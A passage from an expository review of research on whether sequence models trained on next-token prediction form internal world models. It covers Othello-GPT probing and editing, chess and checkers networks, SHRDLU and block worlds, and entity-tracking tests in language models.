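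Even an optimal predictor could score badly if some legal moves rarely or never appear in the data, because it should give those moves little or no probability.

### What a low loss does guarantee

Low loss still has consequences for longer continuations. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, asked whether a test could tell a model's text from real text. The test takes the beginning of a real document followed by *k* tokens, either the document's own or the model's, and outputs 0 or 1. Its *advantage* is the difference between how often it outputs 1 for the model's tokens and how often it does for the real ones, averaged over positions in documents from the training distribution.

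Cao and Vempala proved that if a recurrent network minimises next-token loss within a suitable size limit, no test of bounded size and running time has an advantage greater than *ε* against it. The required network size grows only polynomially with *k*, 1/*ε* and the size of the tests, and does not depend on document length.

The proof turns a successful test into a better predictor. Suppose a test has advantage *α* because it outputs 1 more often for the model's continuations. One can then build a slightly larger network that lowers the probability of those continuations and rescales the rest. This reduces the loss per token by at least

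$$\frac{\alpha^2}{4k}$$

So if a slightly larger network cannot lower the loss by *ε*²/4*k*, no test within the bounds has an advantage above *ε*. The loss can fall by that much only a limited number of times, because it starts at a finite value and cannot go below zero. Cao and Vempala pick the starting network size at random from a wide range, and with probability at least 0.9 they need to try only two sizes. Nobody has to know what the tests are. For example, if a small network could check a derivation in arithmetic, a large enough loss-minimising network would produce derivations that pass the check about as often as those in the data.

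The theorem concerns recurrent networks with the lowest loss possible for their size, which ordinary training may not find. The running time can also grow exponentially with *k*, and Cao and Vempala think this is unavoidable for some data. For example, if each text gives a large number followed by its prime factors, a test can check the factors by multiplying them, but finding them is believed to be infeasible.

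They also give a simpler bound that holds for any language model, including a transformer. If *E* is the excess loss per token, measured with natural logarithms, then

$$\text{advantage} \le \sqrt{\frac{kE}{2}}$$

With an excess of 0.001 and a window of 10 tokens, no test can have an advantage above 7%. With 100 tokens, the limit rises to 22% because small errors accumulate.

This is consistent with the Connect-4 example, because the guarantee covers an average and allows an error of *ε*. Suppose the predictor that ignores the board continues random games for ten moves at a time. The best possible test is to look for an illegal move, since the predictor gives every legal continuation either the right probability or too little. That test has an advantage of only about 4%, because most ten-move windows come before any column is full. The predictor therefore passes if *ε* is 5% but fails if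 *ε* is 1%. At 1%, a network that satisfies the theorem would need some information about which columns are full, but the theorem's bound on the network's size grows with 1/*ε*⁴, so the bound is 625 times larger than at 5%.

The guarantee also gives little protection against beginnings chosen to cause errors. Balogh and Jelasity tested this with 24 chess transformers of 86 million parameters each. The networks trained on the largest datasets predicted legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time on their test games. The researchers then had an opponent play White and always choose the legal move that made the network assign the highest probability to an illegal reply.

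Against a network trained on ten million random games, this strategy produced an illegal reply in 97% of 1,000 games. When White instead played the legal moves to which the network gave the highest probability, the figure was 17%. A network trained on 16 million human games made an illegal move in about 39% of games against the same opponent when the games started from openings in its training data, and in 86% when they started with 60 random legal moves.

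A network is sound if it always chooses a legal move after a valid beginning, and none of the 24 networks was sound. Game length explains part of the failure rate, since many networks became very unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data.

### Training a network to keep more of the past

If next-token loss is a weak constraint, one response is to change the training objective. *The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of what a transformer can discard under ordinary training. The data consist of two equally frequent sequences, ACA and BCB. C follows both A and B, so a transformer can have the same final-layer vector after either one. It can still predict the third token perfectly, because at C it can look back at the first token. But the vector after the first token is only enough to predict the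 second token, not the third.

Predicting several future tokens separately does not always solve the problem. In a second example, the sequences are DAA, DBB, SAB and SBA, so the last two tokens match after D and differ after S. After either first token, each of the next two is equally likely to be A or B. A network that predicts these two tokens separately can therefore treat D and S alike, even though they lead to different pairs.

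Hu and colleagues' solution adds a second transformer that reads the end of a sequence backwards. The system uses the two transformers' vectors to predict the token after the beginning and the token before the end. Hu and colleagues proved that if these predictions are perfect for every beginning and ending, the first transformer's vector is a sufficient statistic for the whole future.

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* describes a cheaper method. Alongside the transformer, the researchers train a small network *g* to predict the transformer's next final-layer vector *h* from its current one and the next token:

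$$\hat{h}_{t+1} = g(h_t, x_{t+1})$$

If the next-token and vector predictions are both perfect, *h* must be a sufficient statistic for the whole future. The argument is essentially the earlier one for recurrent networks, with *g* as the update.

The experiments showed gains even though the predictions were only approximate. In Countdown, a task where a model combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, accuracy rose from 33.1% with ordinary training to 54.8% when *g* predicted one step ahead, and to 58.7% with eight steps. On the taxi routes, the compression score rose from 0.65 to 0.71.

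A third task was to track even shuffles of five objects. Two-layer transformers trained on sequences of 12 shuffles failed on sequences of 36, with or without the extra objective. But when the researchers ran the step-by-step update *g* on its own after the first shuffle, it was more than 95% accurate on the longer sequences.

Gains on ordinary text were much smaller. For models with 1.3 billion parameters, average accuracy on a set of language benchmarks rose from 58.8% to 59.2% with the better of two settings. This happened even though the models predicted the next token slightly less well, with a loss about 0.05 bits per token higher.

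### Predicting several tokens at once

*Multi-token prediction* trains a network to predict the next few tokens from each position, usually through separate output layers. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared it with ordinary training on planning tasks. All the models still generated one token at a time when tested.

In one task, a network was given a graph with two paths leading out from a start node and had to produce the path to a given end node. Only the first step required a choice, since every later node had a single outgoing edge. Networks trained in the ordinary way guessed the first step and were right 50% of the time. Networks that also learned to predict the token after next reached 100% with 500,000 training examples.

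Ordinary training fails differently here than in Connect-4, because guessing between two paths adds a full bit of loss at the first step. A much better predictor exists, but training does not find it. Hu and colleagues proved that once a network has learned to follow the edges, learning the first step is at least as hard as learning the parity of a string of bits, which is known to be very hard for the usual training methods.

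Huang and colleagues proved that the extra prediction makes the solution easier to find for a simplified two-layer transformer. The first layer learns to attend to the end node, and then the second learns to follow the edge backwards from it. In larger experiments, predicting seven tokens raised accuracy from 10.4% to 87.5% on 3-SAT, which involves finding true and false values that satisfy a logical formula. It raised accuracy only from 60.3% to 64.9% on their version of Countdown.

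Multi-token prediction can also make a network's model of its world worse in some respects. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, found that it makes a network's vectors for different histories more similar when those histories lead to the same future token. This helps when the histories have reached the same state, but it can blur differences between states. In a small linear model trained on the paths A→C→E and B→D→E, predicting two steps ahead strengthened the connection from A to D, which never occurred in the data. This happened because C and D both lead to E, so training on E affected them together.

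The same effect appeared in transformers trained to find routes through a network of 100 nodes laid out like city streets. As the number of predicted tokens rose from one to four, the total probability of legal moves fell from 99.8% to 98.9%. Zhong and colleagues reduced this problem by also training the transformers to match their predicted vectors to the ones they compute after reading the intermediate tokens. With four tokens, this raised the probability of legal moves to 99.4%, still below the 99.8% for ordinary next-token training. But it made the vectors for the same position and destination more alike than either of the other methods did.

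## Evidence from Othello and other board games

The Connect-4 predictor produced nearly perfect output even though it had no information about the board, so researchers also look inside networks trained on game records. Most of this work uses Othello, which has simple rules but a board position that is hard to work out from a list of moves.

### How a list of moves hides the board

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. The game starts with two discs of each colour on the four central squares, with matching colours diagonally opposite. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour. All trapped discs then change colour.

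If Black opens at C5 in Othello, the white disc on D5 lies between black discs on C5 and E5, so it turns black. If White replies at C6, the disc lies on a diagonal between white discs on C6 and E4 and turns white again. It has changed colour twice, but D5 does not appear in the game record, "C5, C6". Beckmann and Queloz point out that in chess, one can tell much more directly from the record which piece stands where.

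As in tic-tac-toe, a network can easily find the empty squares from the record. It also needs the colours of the discs to work out which moves are legal, but these are harder to find because any later move may change them. The record also leaves out passes, which occur when a player has no legal move, so the network can't always tell whose turn it is by counting moves.

### Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on such records. (Three of them, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, later proposed the definitions of learned, emergent and causal world models discussed above.) The network has eight layers, a residual stream of 512 numbers and about 25 million parameters. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square outside the central four. Each token started with a random vector, so the initial vectors didn't encode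 which squares were neighbours.

The main training set contained 20 million games of random legal moves. With random play, the optimal predictor gives every legal move the same probability and every illegal move zero. On new games, the network's most probable move was illegal in 0.01% of positions, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. For a second version, trained on tournament games, the rate was 5.17%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this version also failed coherence tests that a network trained on random games passed.

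Checking only the most probable move is a lenient test. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks of the same size and compared all their predicted probabilities with the correct ones. On ordinary Othello, the average divergence was about 0.5% of that for a predictor that gives every token the same probability. These networks are therefore close to optimal on typical games, but not perfect.

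To test for memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another network on 20 million games that never opened with C5, one of Black's four possible first moves. This excluded a quarter of all possible games. The network's error rate was still only 0.02%, although it had seen none of the test sequences. It may have seen some of the same boards, since different sequences can lead to the same position.

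The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activations. Guessing "empty" every time would be wrong for 47% of squares. The lowest error rates, over all layers, were:

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on tournament games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The nonlinear probe is a small neural network, so it might have computed the board from information about the moves instead of reading it from the activations. The untrained network helps rule this out, because its activations also carry information about the moves, yet the nonlinear probe did hardly better on them than the linear one.

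### Changing one square

The researchers edited the network's activations to test whether it used the board. They picked a square and calculated the small change that would make the probe classify it as a different colour. They applied this change to the activations for the latest move in every layer from the fourth to the last. Editing a single layer was not enough, because the next layer could restore the original colour from information that the edit had not changed.

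If the altered board had *N* legal moves, the error count was the number of illegal moves among the network's *N* most probable moves plus the number of legal moves missing from them. Without the edit, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors when judged against the altered board, and with the edit they averaged 0.12. On 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

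The boards that no legal game can reach are especially informative because a table of stored games would have no entry for them, but Othello-GPT still predicted the right moves. This is strong evidence that it calculates legal moves from a representation in which individual squares can vary separately.

Li and colleagues also used the edits to see which squares each prediction depended on. In the network trained on random games, these were almost always the squares that made the predicted move legal. In the network trained on tournament games, many other squares mattered too, which makes sense because good players consider more than legality.

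These experiments changed the activations at one move and measured only the next prediction. They show that Othello-GPT uses an internal representation of the board, but not that it computes each board state by updating the previous one.

### Mine, yours and empty

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that Othello-GPT represents discs as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white. With these labels, a linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with about 75% for black and white labels on the same network. This is a simpler explanation for the large gap between linear and nonlinear probes, which had suggested that Othello-GPT stored the board in a complicated form.

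A little arithmetic explains the difference. For an occupied square, let *m* be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *s* be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The colour *c*, with +1 for black and −1 for white, is then

$$c = s \times m$$

A linear probe can add *s* and *m* but cannot multiply them. Since each player is about to move roughly half the time, *m* alone gives almost no information about the colour. The linear probe for black and white could still identify empty squares. About 53% of squares are empty on average, so a probe that found all of them and guessed the colours of the rest would be right about 76% of the time, close to the 75% the linear probe achieved.

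The new coding also made editing easier. Instead of calculating a change step by step, Nanda and colleagues added the probe's vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the residual stream at every layer. The average number of errors, counted as before, was:

| Edit | No change to activations | Earlier method | Adding a vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Removing a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

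A later check suggests that this is the only linear representation of the board after the sixth of the network's eight layers. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, removed the directions that a probe used there, then trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe's accuracy was 33%, no better than choosing at random among the three labels.

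Coding the board as "mine" and "yours" suits the architecture. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that read only every second move and so collected one player's moves. Such a head can separate "mine" from "yours" without knowing which player is Black. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that the model's most probable move was legal in 99.94% of positions overall but in only 98.67% of positions after a pass. This may be because a pass breaks the alternation between players.

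The failure of linear probes to find black and white therefore reflected the researchers' labels as much as the network. Nanda and colleagues warn against projecting human preconceptions onto a network. They imagine a model of physics with a neuron that stores the square of the distance between two objects. Someone probing for distance would call this representation nonlinear, although the squared distance is the quantity that appears in Newton's law of gravitation.

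Researchers who try many labels may also find one that fits by luck, or one that is easy to guess from the input. *How High Is 0.6?* therefore compares Othello probes with baselines that don't compute which discs have changed colour. The baseline with the most information uses who played on each square and how long ago, which gives the board as it would look if discs kept their original colour. Compared with these baselines, the evidence for a world model is strongest when discs are labelled "mine" and "yours". The successful edits are further evidence that these labels match something the network uses.

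Nanda and colleagues also found signs that the network's internal board does not fully explain its move predictions. From about move 30, the network sometimes had all the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the board, which should not happen if it always computed the board first and the legal moves second. This became more common towards the end of the game. The pattern remained when the researchers checked only the squares that made each move legal.

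Late in the game most squares are full, and an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so simpler rules may be enough to predict legal moves. But the network still used its internal board, since edits to it in the second half of the game reduced the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The board and some shortcuts apparently contribute to the same predictions, much as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg expected of trained networks in general.

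### Seven language models

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven language models: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, every model's most probable move was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. After training on two million games, the error rates were still between about 8% and 17%. Pretraining on ordinary text often made the models worse at Othello. Even the models trained on the full set had error rates of 3% to 6% when they had to produce two moves in a row.

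Yuan and Søgaard looked for evidence of an internal board without relying on probes. They borrowed a method for matching the vocabularies of two languages when no dictionary is available. It takes the final-layer vectors from two models and fits a linear map that makes one set resemble the other. The unsupervised version runs without information about which vectors come from the same game. It trains a separate network to tell the two sets apart, adjusts the map until that network fails, and then refines the match. On random games, the matched vectors had an average cosine similarity between 0.73 and 0.97, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

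Yuan and Søgaard's results add evidence that models with different designs organise Othello games in similar ways. Because their method uses no board labels, it also avoids the worry that a probe, rather than the model, has learned the board. They call their results considerably stronger evidence for the world model hypothesis than that of earlier studies.

That conclusion goes too far, because the method compares models only with each other, not with the board. Two models could match well because both represent the number of moves played or which squares are taken. The models in this comparison were also trained on only 20,000 games. In the versions trained on random games, 27% to 38% of the moves rated most probable were illegal, so the similarity between models cannot show that they represented the board accurately.

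Yuan and Søgaard also report no similarity score for unrelated vectors. In a different comparison, Chawla and colleagues reached a similarity score of 0.68 just by rotating randomly shuffled probe weights to fit each other. That figure does not apply directly to Yuan and Søgaard's method, but it shows why a high score should be compared with a baseline.

Yuan and Søgaard also report that the vectors for neighbouring squares tend to be similar. Beckmann and Queloz found a clearer spatial pattern in Othello-GPT. When they reduced the directions for the squares to two dimensions, the directions formed a recognisable grid. They caution that nobody has shown that the network uses this arrangement. Li and colleagues had found a weaker, jumbled grid even in an untrained network, so part of the pattern may come from the probing method.

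### A bag of heuristics

None of this explains how Othello-GPT works out the colours of the discs. A hand-written program would replay the game and apply one rule after each move: look in all eight directions and flip any trapped discs. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, looked for such an algorithm in the model and instead found many small rules, each tied to a particular part of the board.

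For example, the researchers examined one second-layer neuron by comparing the vector it adds to the residual stream with the directions of the board probes. When active, the neuron shifted the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards belonging to the opponent. It was active when B4 and C4 were already occupied and the last move was A4. The researchers traced part of this rule to the first layer, where attention heads pass on information about whether B4 appears earlier in the record. If it does not, a first-layer neuron suppresses the second-layer one.

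The rule makes sense because A4 is at the edge of the board, and a player who moves there often traps the discs below it. Those discs then belong to that player, who is the opponent of whoever moves next. But the neuron doesn't detect whether the discs were actually trapped, so in some positions it assigns B4 or C4 to the wrong player, and components in later layers correct the mistake. The researchers saw the assigned owner of many squares change back and forth between layers in this way.

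The researchers found that neurons specialised in a similar way for predicting legal moves. Othello has 1,036 local patterns that make a move legal, such as an empty G1 next to a line of opposing discs with one's own disc at the far end. For 75% of these patterns, the researchers found a neuron in the later layers that detected a group of patterns for the same move almost perfectly. Other neurons responded mainly to the number of moves played, which helps predict legal moves because nobody can reach a corner in the first few moves.

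Lin and colleagues' best guess was that Othello-GPT's algorithm is just a bag of independent heuristics, although they could not rule out a compact algorithm alongside it. Readers of the post questioned the contrast between heuristics and an algorithm. One compared the network to a circuit that adds two numbers in a fixed number of steps. Each part of that circuit performs only a simple local check, and the algorithm is hard to recognise because everything happens at once. On this view, the important question is whether a short description could generate the whole list of rules, because then the network might be running a proper algorithm in parallel.

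Another reader pointed out two reasons this network can't use the obvious algorithm. Eight layers are too few to replay a long game, and each layer can read only what earlier positions had computed up to the same depth. If the board after move 20 is complete only in the sixth layer, the early layers at move 21 cannot start from it. The network has to recompute each board from the moves and from partly processed information.

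The heuristics are therefore compatible with the evidence that the network represents the board. Many of them help compute that representation or use it, and the edits work because later neurons depend on it. But the heuristics are evidence against the stronger claim that the network contains Othello's rules in a general form. A program with the general rule would handle every line on the board equally well, whereas a network with separate rules can lack the ones for just one corner. Lin and colleagues suggest that such gaps could explain the network's rare illegal predictions, but they had not examined those errors.

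The network may have learned this solution because of its size. Lin and colleagues note that 25 million parameters leave plenty of room to store separate rules for a simple game, so their finding may not hold for smaller networks or harder tasks.

Singh and colleagues automated the search for such rules. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree, a chain of at most four yes-or-no questions, to predict its activation from the board and the last move. The trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in the sixth layer. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced the well-predicted neurons with the output of their trees, but its accuracy dropped sharply when they removed those neurons.

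They also tested individual rules. They took positions where a square was legal along one particular line and switched off the neurons that should detect that line. The square's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 5.8% of cases, compared with 1.5% when the square was legal along a different line. Outside the central 16 squares, the figures were 7.7% and 0.8%. The rules clearly matter, but in most positions the move kept more than 1% of its original probability with the neurons switched off, so other parts of the network must support the same predictions.

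Some of those parts may be less local. Nanda and colleagues had found that Othello-GPT also represents which discs changed colour on the latest move, and that editing this information altered its predictions. Singh and colleagues cite later work by Jim Maar, who found circuits that pass changes of ownership from one move to another and do not fit simple rules. Othello-GPT therefore probably uses more than a bag of independent heuristics.

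### One network for two sets of rules

Chawla and colleagues studied what happens when the rules are uncertain by training networks on a mixture of ordinary Othello and a variant called NoMidFlip, in which only the two outermost trapped discs in a line change colour. The two games differ only when a move traps at least three discs in a line. Many move sequences are legal in both games but lead to different boards, and the sequences are not labelled by game.

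The optimal predictor then needs a belief about the game as well as the boards. If *V*(*s*, *g*) is the set of legal moves after the sequence *s* in game *g*, the correct probability of a move *x* is

$$\Pr(x \mid s) = \sum_{g} \Pr(g \mid s)\,\frac{\mathbf{1}[x \in V(s,g)]}{|V(s,g)|}$$

where **1** equals one if the move is legal in that game and zero otherwise. Suppose that the two games are equally likely, one allows four moves and the other allows the same four plus a fifth. Each of the first four moves should get a probability of 1/8 + 1/10 = 22.5%, and the fifth should get 10%.

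The networks came close to these predictions without building two separate boards. The directions for each square were nearly the same in both games, and editing one game's board with the other game's vectors worked almost as well as using its own. The directions differed most on squares where the two games were most likely to disagree. From the fifth layer on, a probe could also recover the probability of each game with about 90% accuracy.

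The researchers traced the choice between games to a small circuit in the fourth and fifth layers. Disabling it reduced the total probability of legal moves only from 99.9% to 96.4%, but raised the probability of moves legal only in the wrong game about a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1.15%. A researcher who looked only at overall accuracy could easily have missed what this circuit did.

A second variant, DelFlank, removes trapped discs from the board and allows far more moves, so a random DelFlank game is very unlikely to stay legal in ordinary Othello for long. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, the researchers expected about 19,500 to remain legal in both games at move 5, 19 at move 10 and no more than about one after move 12. On longer sequences legal in both games, probes recovered the ordinary board with about 99% accuracy but the DelFlank board with only 67%. The network had largely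 stopped representing the DelFlank board on these sequences, where it was almost never needed for prediction.

In a third experiment, the researchers kept the rules the same but scrambled the names of the squares in half of the games. The directions for the two sets of names had a similarity of only 0.03 at first, but a rotation raised it to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for shuffled weights. Applying a single rotation to the activations in any layer but the last also turned good predictions for one set of names into good predictions for the other. The board representation evidently reflects how the squares relate to each other, and the names affect only its orientation.

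### Chess and checkers

Before the Othello work, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues trained language models on chess records in *Learning Chess Blindfolded* (2021). Their notation gives the square a piece leaves and then the square it reaches, so the researchers could supply the first square and check whether the model completed the move legally. The models did so with high accuracy, which suggested that they tracked the board. But as Li and colleagues note, Toshniwal's team did not examine how the models represented the board.

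In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024), Adam Karvonen trained networks to predict the next character in records of real chess games. Linear probes recovered the board from the networks' activations, and editing the represented board changed the predicted moves. The networks also estimated the players' skill, which fits the theory of belief states because skill affects the next move but isn't visible on the board. Adding a vector for high skill to the activations raised a network's win rate by a factor of up to 2.6.

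The Othello results do not carry over to every chess network. Balogh and Jelasity used an opponent that forced illegal replies from all 24 of their networks. They also trained probes to recover the board, and found that in most of the networks the recovered board had no causal role in predicting the next move. Chess rules also depend on facts that the current position does not show, such as whether the king has already moved and so can no longer castle. A probe for the 64 squares can therefore miss part of the state.

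Joshi, Sharma and Modi reported more tentative results for checkers in *CheckersGPT* (2024). They trained networks on computer-generated and human games and found what they called a hint of a world model. Linear probes recovered the board better from larger networks.

Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine, receives the board directly, with each square treated as a token, so it does not need to reconstruct the position from a list of moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that Leela represents the best moves for later turns and that, in some positions, its choice of move depends on them. This is evidence of looking ahead, which the Othello experiments did not test. However, Leela learned to choose strong moves and evaluate positions, not to predict game records.

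## Evidence from block worlds and other small text worlds

The board-game experiments used records of coded moves. Researchers have run similar experiments on small worlds described in ordinary words, such as blocks on a table, liquids in beakers and objects in boxes. Many of the networks in these experiments had already learned from general text, so the experiments are closer to how people use language models.

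### SHRDLU's hand-written model

Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU, an early program with a hand-built model of a tabletop, at MIT between 1968 and 1970. Users typed requests in English, and the program answered questions and moved blocks and pyramids. It stored the position of every object, updated the positions when it moved something, and kept a record of what it had done.

In Winograd's best-known dialogue, the user asks SHRDLU to stack up both red blocks and either a green cube or a pyramid. The user then asks which cube is on the table, and SHRDLU answers that it is the large green one supporting the red pyramid. The answer depends on where the cubes are at that moment, which the question doesn't state. The user also asks what the red cube supported before SHRDLU cleared it, and that answer depends on an earlier arrangement. Winograd later said that SHRDLU had only some chance of answering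 questions outside this dialogue. The philosopher John Haugeland objected that such micro-worlds leave out what makes the real world hard to understand.

Hesse (2025), in *SHRDLU*, gave the inputs from this dialogue to three OpenAI models of the time, which could grasp, move and release the blocks with commands like SHRDLU's own. The maximum score was 41:

| System | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Original SHRDLU demonstration | 40 | unknown |
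| Student translation of the surviving SHRDLU code | 13 | about $0 |
| gpt-5-nano | 13 | $0.16 |
| gpt-5.1 | 32 | $15.69 |
| gpt-5-pro | 38 | $94.96 |

The original demonstration replays a script based on SHRDLU's recorded output, so its score does not show how the program would handle new input. Hesse ran the test only once and calls the scoring a bit ad hoc, partly because the systems moved different blocks and ended up with different arrangements.

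The models received the world state directly as structured data. To say which cube was on the table, a model had to match the question to the data, without having to work out the arrangement from earlier moves. The test therefore measures how well a model uses a state given in the prompt, not whether it can infer one from text. To test inference, a researcher could describe the blocks once at the start and have the model track changes from the dialogue alone.

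### What the next word depends on

Suppose a network learns only from records of block moves, with no stored positions to consult. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) gives a standard version of the rules. A block is clear if no other block is on top of it. Only a clear block can move, and it can go to the table or onto another clear block. Here is a short record with three blocks:

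| Latest sentence | Towers, from bottom to top | Legal next moves |
|---|---|---|
| B is on A, and C is on the table. | A–B, C | B to C, B to the table, C to B |
| Put B on C. | A, C–B | A to B, B to A, B to the table |
| Put A on B. | C–B–A | A to the table |

If every legal move is equally likely, then after "Put B on C" the optimal predictor assigns probability 2/3 to B being the next block moved, 1/3 to A, and 0 to C, because B is on top of C. If the next sentence is "Put A on B", the one after it is certain.

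The effect of "Put B on C" depends on where the blocks started. If C had started on A, with B on the table, the move would have produced a tower with A at the bottom, then C, then B, and the only legal next move would have been to put B back on the table. The predictor therefore has to combine the starting arrangement with the moves.

But the predictor can work out the arrangement without updating it move by move. Each block is where its latest move put it, or in its starting place if it has not moved, and a block is clear if no other block is on it. A network could look up each block's latest move and ignore the rest of the record. Each block's position is then the kind of memory cell that Liu and colleagues showed a transformer can read in a single layer. Othello is harder in this respect, because a move can recolour discs on squares other than the one played.

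A network trained on SHRDLU-style dialogues could also ignore any pyramid that users never moved or asked about.

### Beakers and text adventures

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, looked for representations of world states in BART and T5, two models pretrained on ordinary text. They used two small worlds, Alchemy and TextWorld. An Alchemy text lists the contents of seven beakers of coloured liquid, then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix them. TextWorld is a text adventure in which a player explores rooms and handles objects. If a chest holds only a key and the player takes it, the chest is then empty, though the text does not include this fact.

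The researchers trained the models further to continue these texts, then fitted linear probes for facts such as "the second beaker has 2 red". In Alchemy, they applied the probe to the vectors for the words that first described the beaker. These vectors can contain information about later instructions because the encoders in BART and T5 read the input in both directions, which would be impossible in a model that reads only from left to right.

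The table shows how often the probe recovered every fact about an individual beaker or object, and how often it recovered every fact about a whole situation. The pretrained models are versions of T5. For the others, the researchers reported the best result from several designs.

| Source of the prediction | Alchemy: each beaker | Alchemy: everything | TextWorld: each object or pair | TextWorld: everything |
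|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and further training | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| Pretraining only | 74.1% | 4.3% | 94.3% | 38.9% |
| Further training only | 62.8% | 1.5% | 81.2% | 14.4% |
| Random weights | 64.9% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
| Guessing that nothing changed | 62.7% | 0.0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |

Pretraining on general text contributed most. Models trained only on Alchemy did no better on single beakers than guessing that nothing had changed, while a pretrained T5 with no training on Alchemy came close to the best result.

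The 75.5% needs to be read with caution, however, because most of the beaker states were easy to predict. Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, reanalysed the Alchemy results and found that 62.7% of the states were the same as at the start. Another 24.9% were beakers that had started with liquid and ended up empty, which can be predicted from an instruction such as "drain the fourth beaker" without knowing what the beaker held before. The probe was right 86.8% of the time on these easy cases, but only 3.1% of the time on the remaining 12.4%. They found similar problems in the other experiments.

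Li, Nye and Andreas also tested whether the models used the information the probe had found. They took two texts with the same starting description, one ending with an instruction to drain the first beaker and the other with an instruction to drain the second. They replaced the vectors for the second beaker in the first text with those from the second text. No actual text produced this combination, which should represent both beakers as empty. After the edit, 75.4% of the instructions that T5 generated made sense with both beakers empty, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two original texts. For BART the share was 57.7%, compared with 20.4% and 16.1%.

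These edits changed the output in the right way, which shows that the models used information about which beakers were empty. But draining a beaker is one of the easy cases, so it is still unclear whether the models could track a beaker through several changes.

### Objects in boxes

Kim and Schuster designed a test with fewer easy cases. A text describes seven boxes that contain up to three objects each, then lists up to 12 operations that put objects into boxes, remove them, or move them between boxes. The model must complete a sentence about what a given box contains, and it gets credit only if it names every object in the box and no others. The researchers assigned everyday objects, such as a book or a bell, to the boxes at random, so knowing where such things usually belong doesn't help.

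"Entity Tracking in Language Models" compares each model with a baseline that guesses up to three objects mentioned in the same clauses as the box. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and two smaller Flan-T5 models mostly repeated the box's starting contents. Only a GPT-3.5 model consistently beat the baseline, and it still got every object right more than a quarter of the time after seven operations on the same box.

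The GPT-3.5 models had trained on code as well as text, and Kim and Schuster suggested that this was the reason, since a program's behaviour depends on the changing values of its variables. Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, tested the idea on open models by comparing each with a version given extra training on code. The extra code clearly helped the DeepSeek model and the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, but made little difference to the smallest Llama 2. Extra training on mathematics gave no consistent benefit, although the models usually received much less extra mathematics than extra code.

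Smaller models can learn the box task if trained on it directly. Kim and Schuster trained T5 this way, and it was nearly perfect on new examples in the same format. When its training examples contained at most two operations, it still predicted more than 45% of box contents correctly after longer sequences. The same architecture trained from random weights mostly answered that boxes were empty, so here too pretraining on general text made a large difference.

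One variant adds the operation "Move contents of Box 3 to Box 5", which does not name the objects. To locate an object after this move, a model has to track what was in Box 3, because searching for the object's name no longer gives its latest position. The trained T5 made almost all its errors on examples that required interpreting such an operation. The GPT-3.5 model's performance on this variant fell quickly towards the baseline as the number of operations grew.

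Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) challenge the importance of code and size in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*. They replaced the boxes with short, readable stories in which people carry objects between places, and asked where one object ended up. In one version of the test, a model was correct if it gave the right place a higher probability than a wrong one. The open Pythia models improved steadily from 53.5% with 70 million parameters to 89.6% with 12 billion. They reached human-level accuracy, which averaged 79.3%, with 410 million. Two models with about 70 billion parameters were nearly perfect at every level of difficulty.

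The participants' accuracy fell as the number of objects and places grew, but it did not depend significantly on how recently the story had mentioned the object. The models also handled stories with invented words or unlikely objects, which suggests that they did not rely on where such objects usually are.

The task is easier than the box test, though. Guessing between two places is right 50% of the time, while listing a box's full contents requires getting several facts right at once. When the Pythia models had to write the answer, they did no better than chance. The comparison with people is also uneven, because participants had 40 seconds to read a story and 15 seconds to answer, whereas a transformer can access every word of the story as it answers.

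### Gathering facts when the question comes

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines the internals of three pretrained models to find out how they reach their answers on the box task. It focuses on CodeLlama-13B, a version of Llama 2 with extra training on code.

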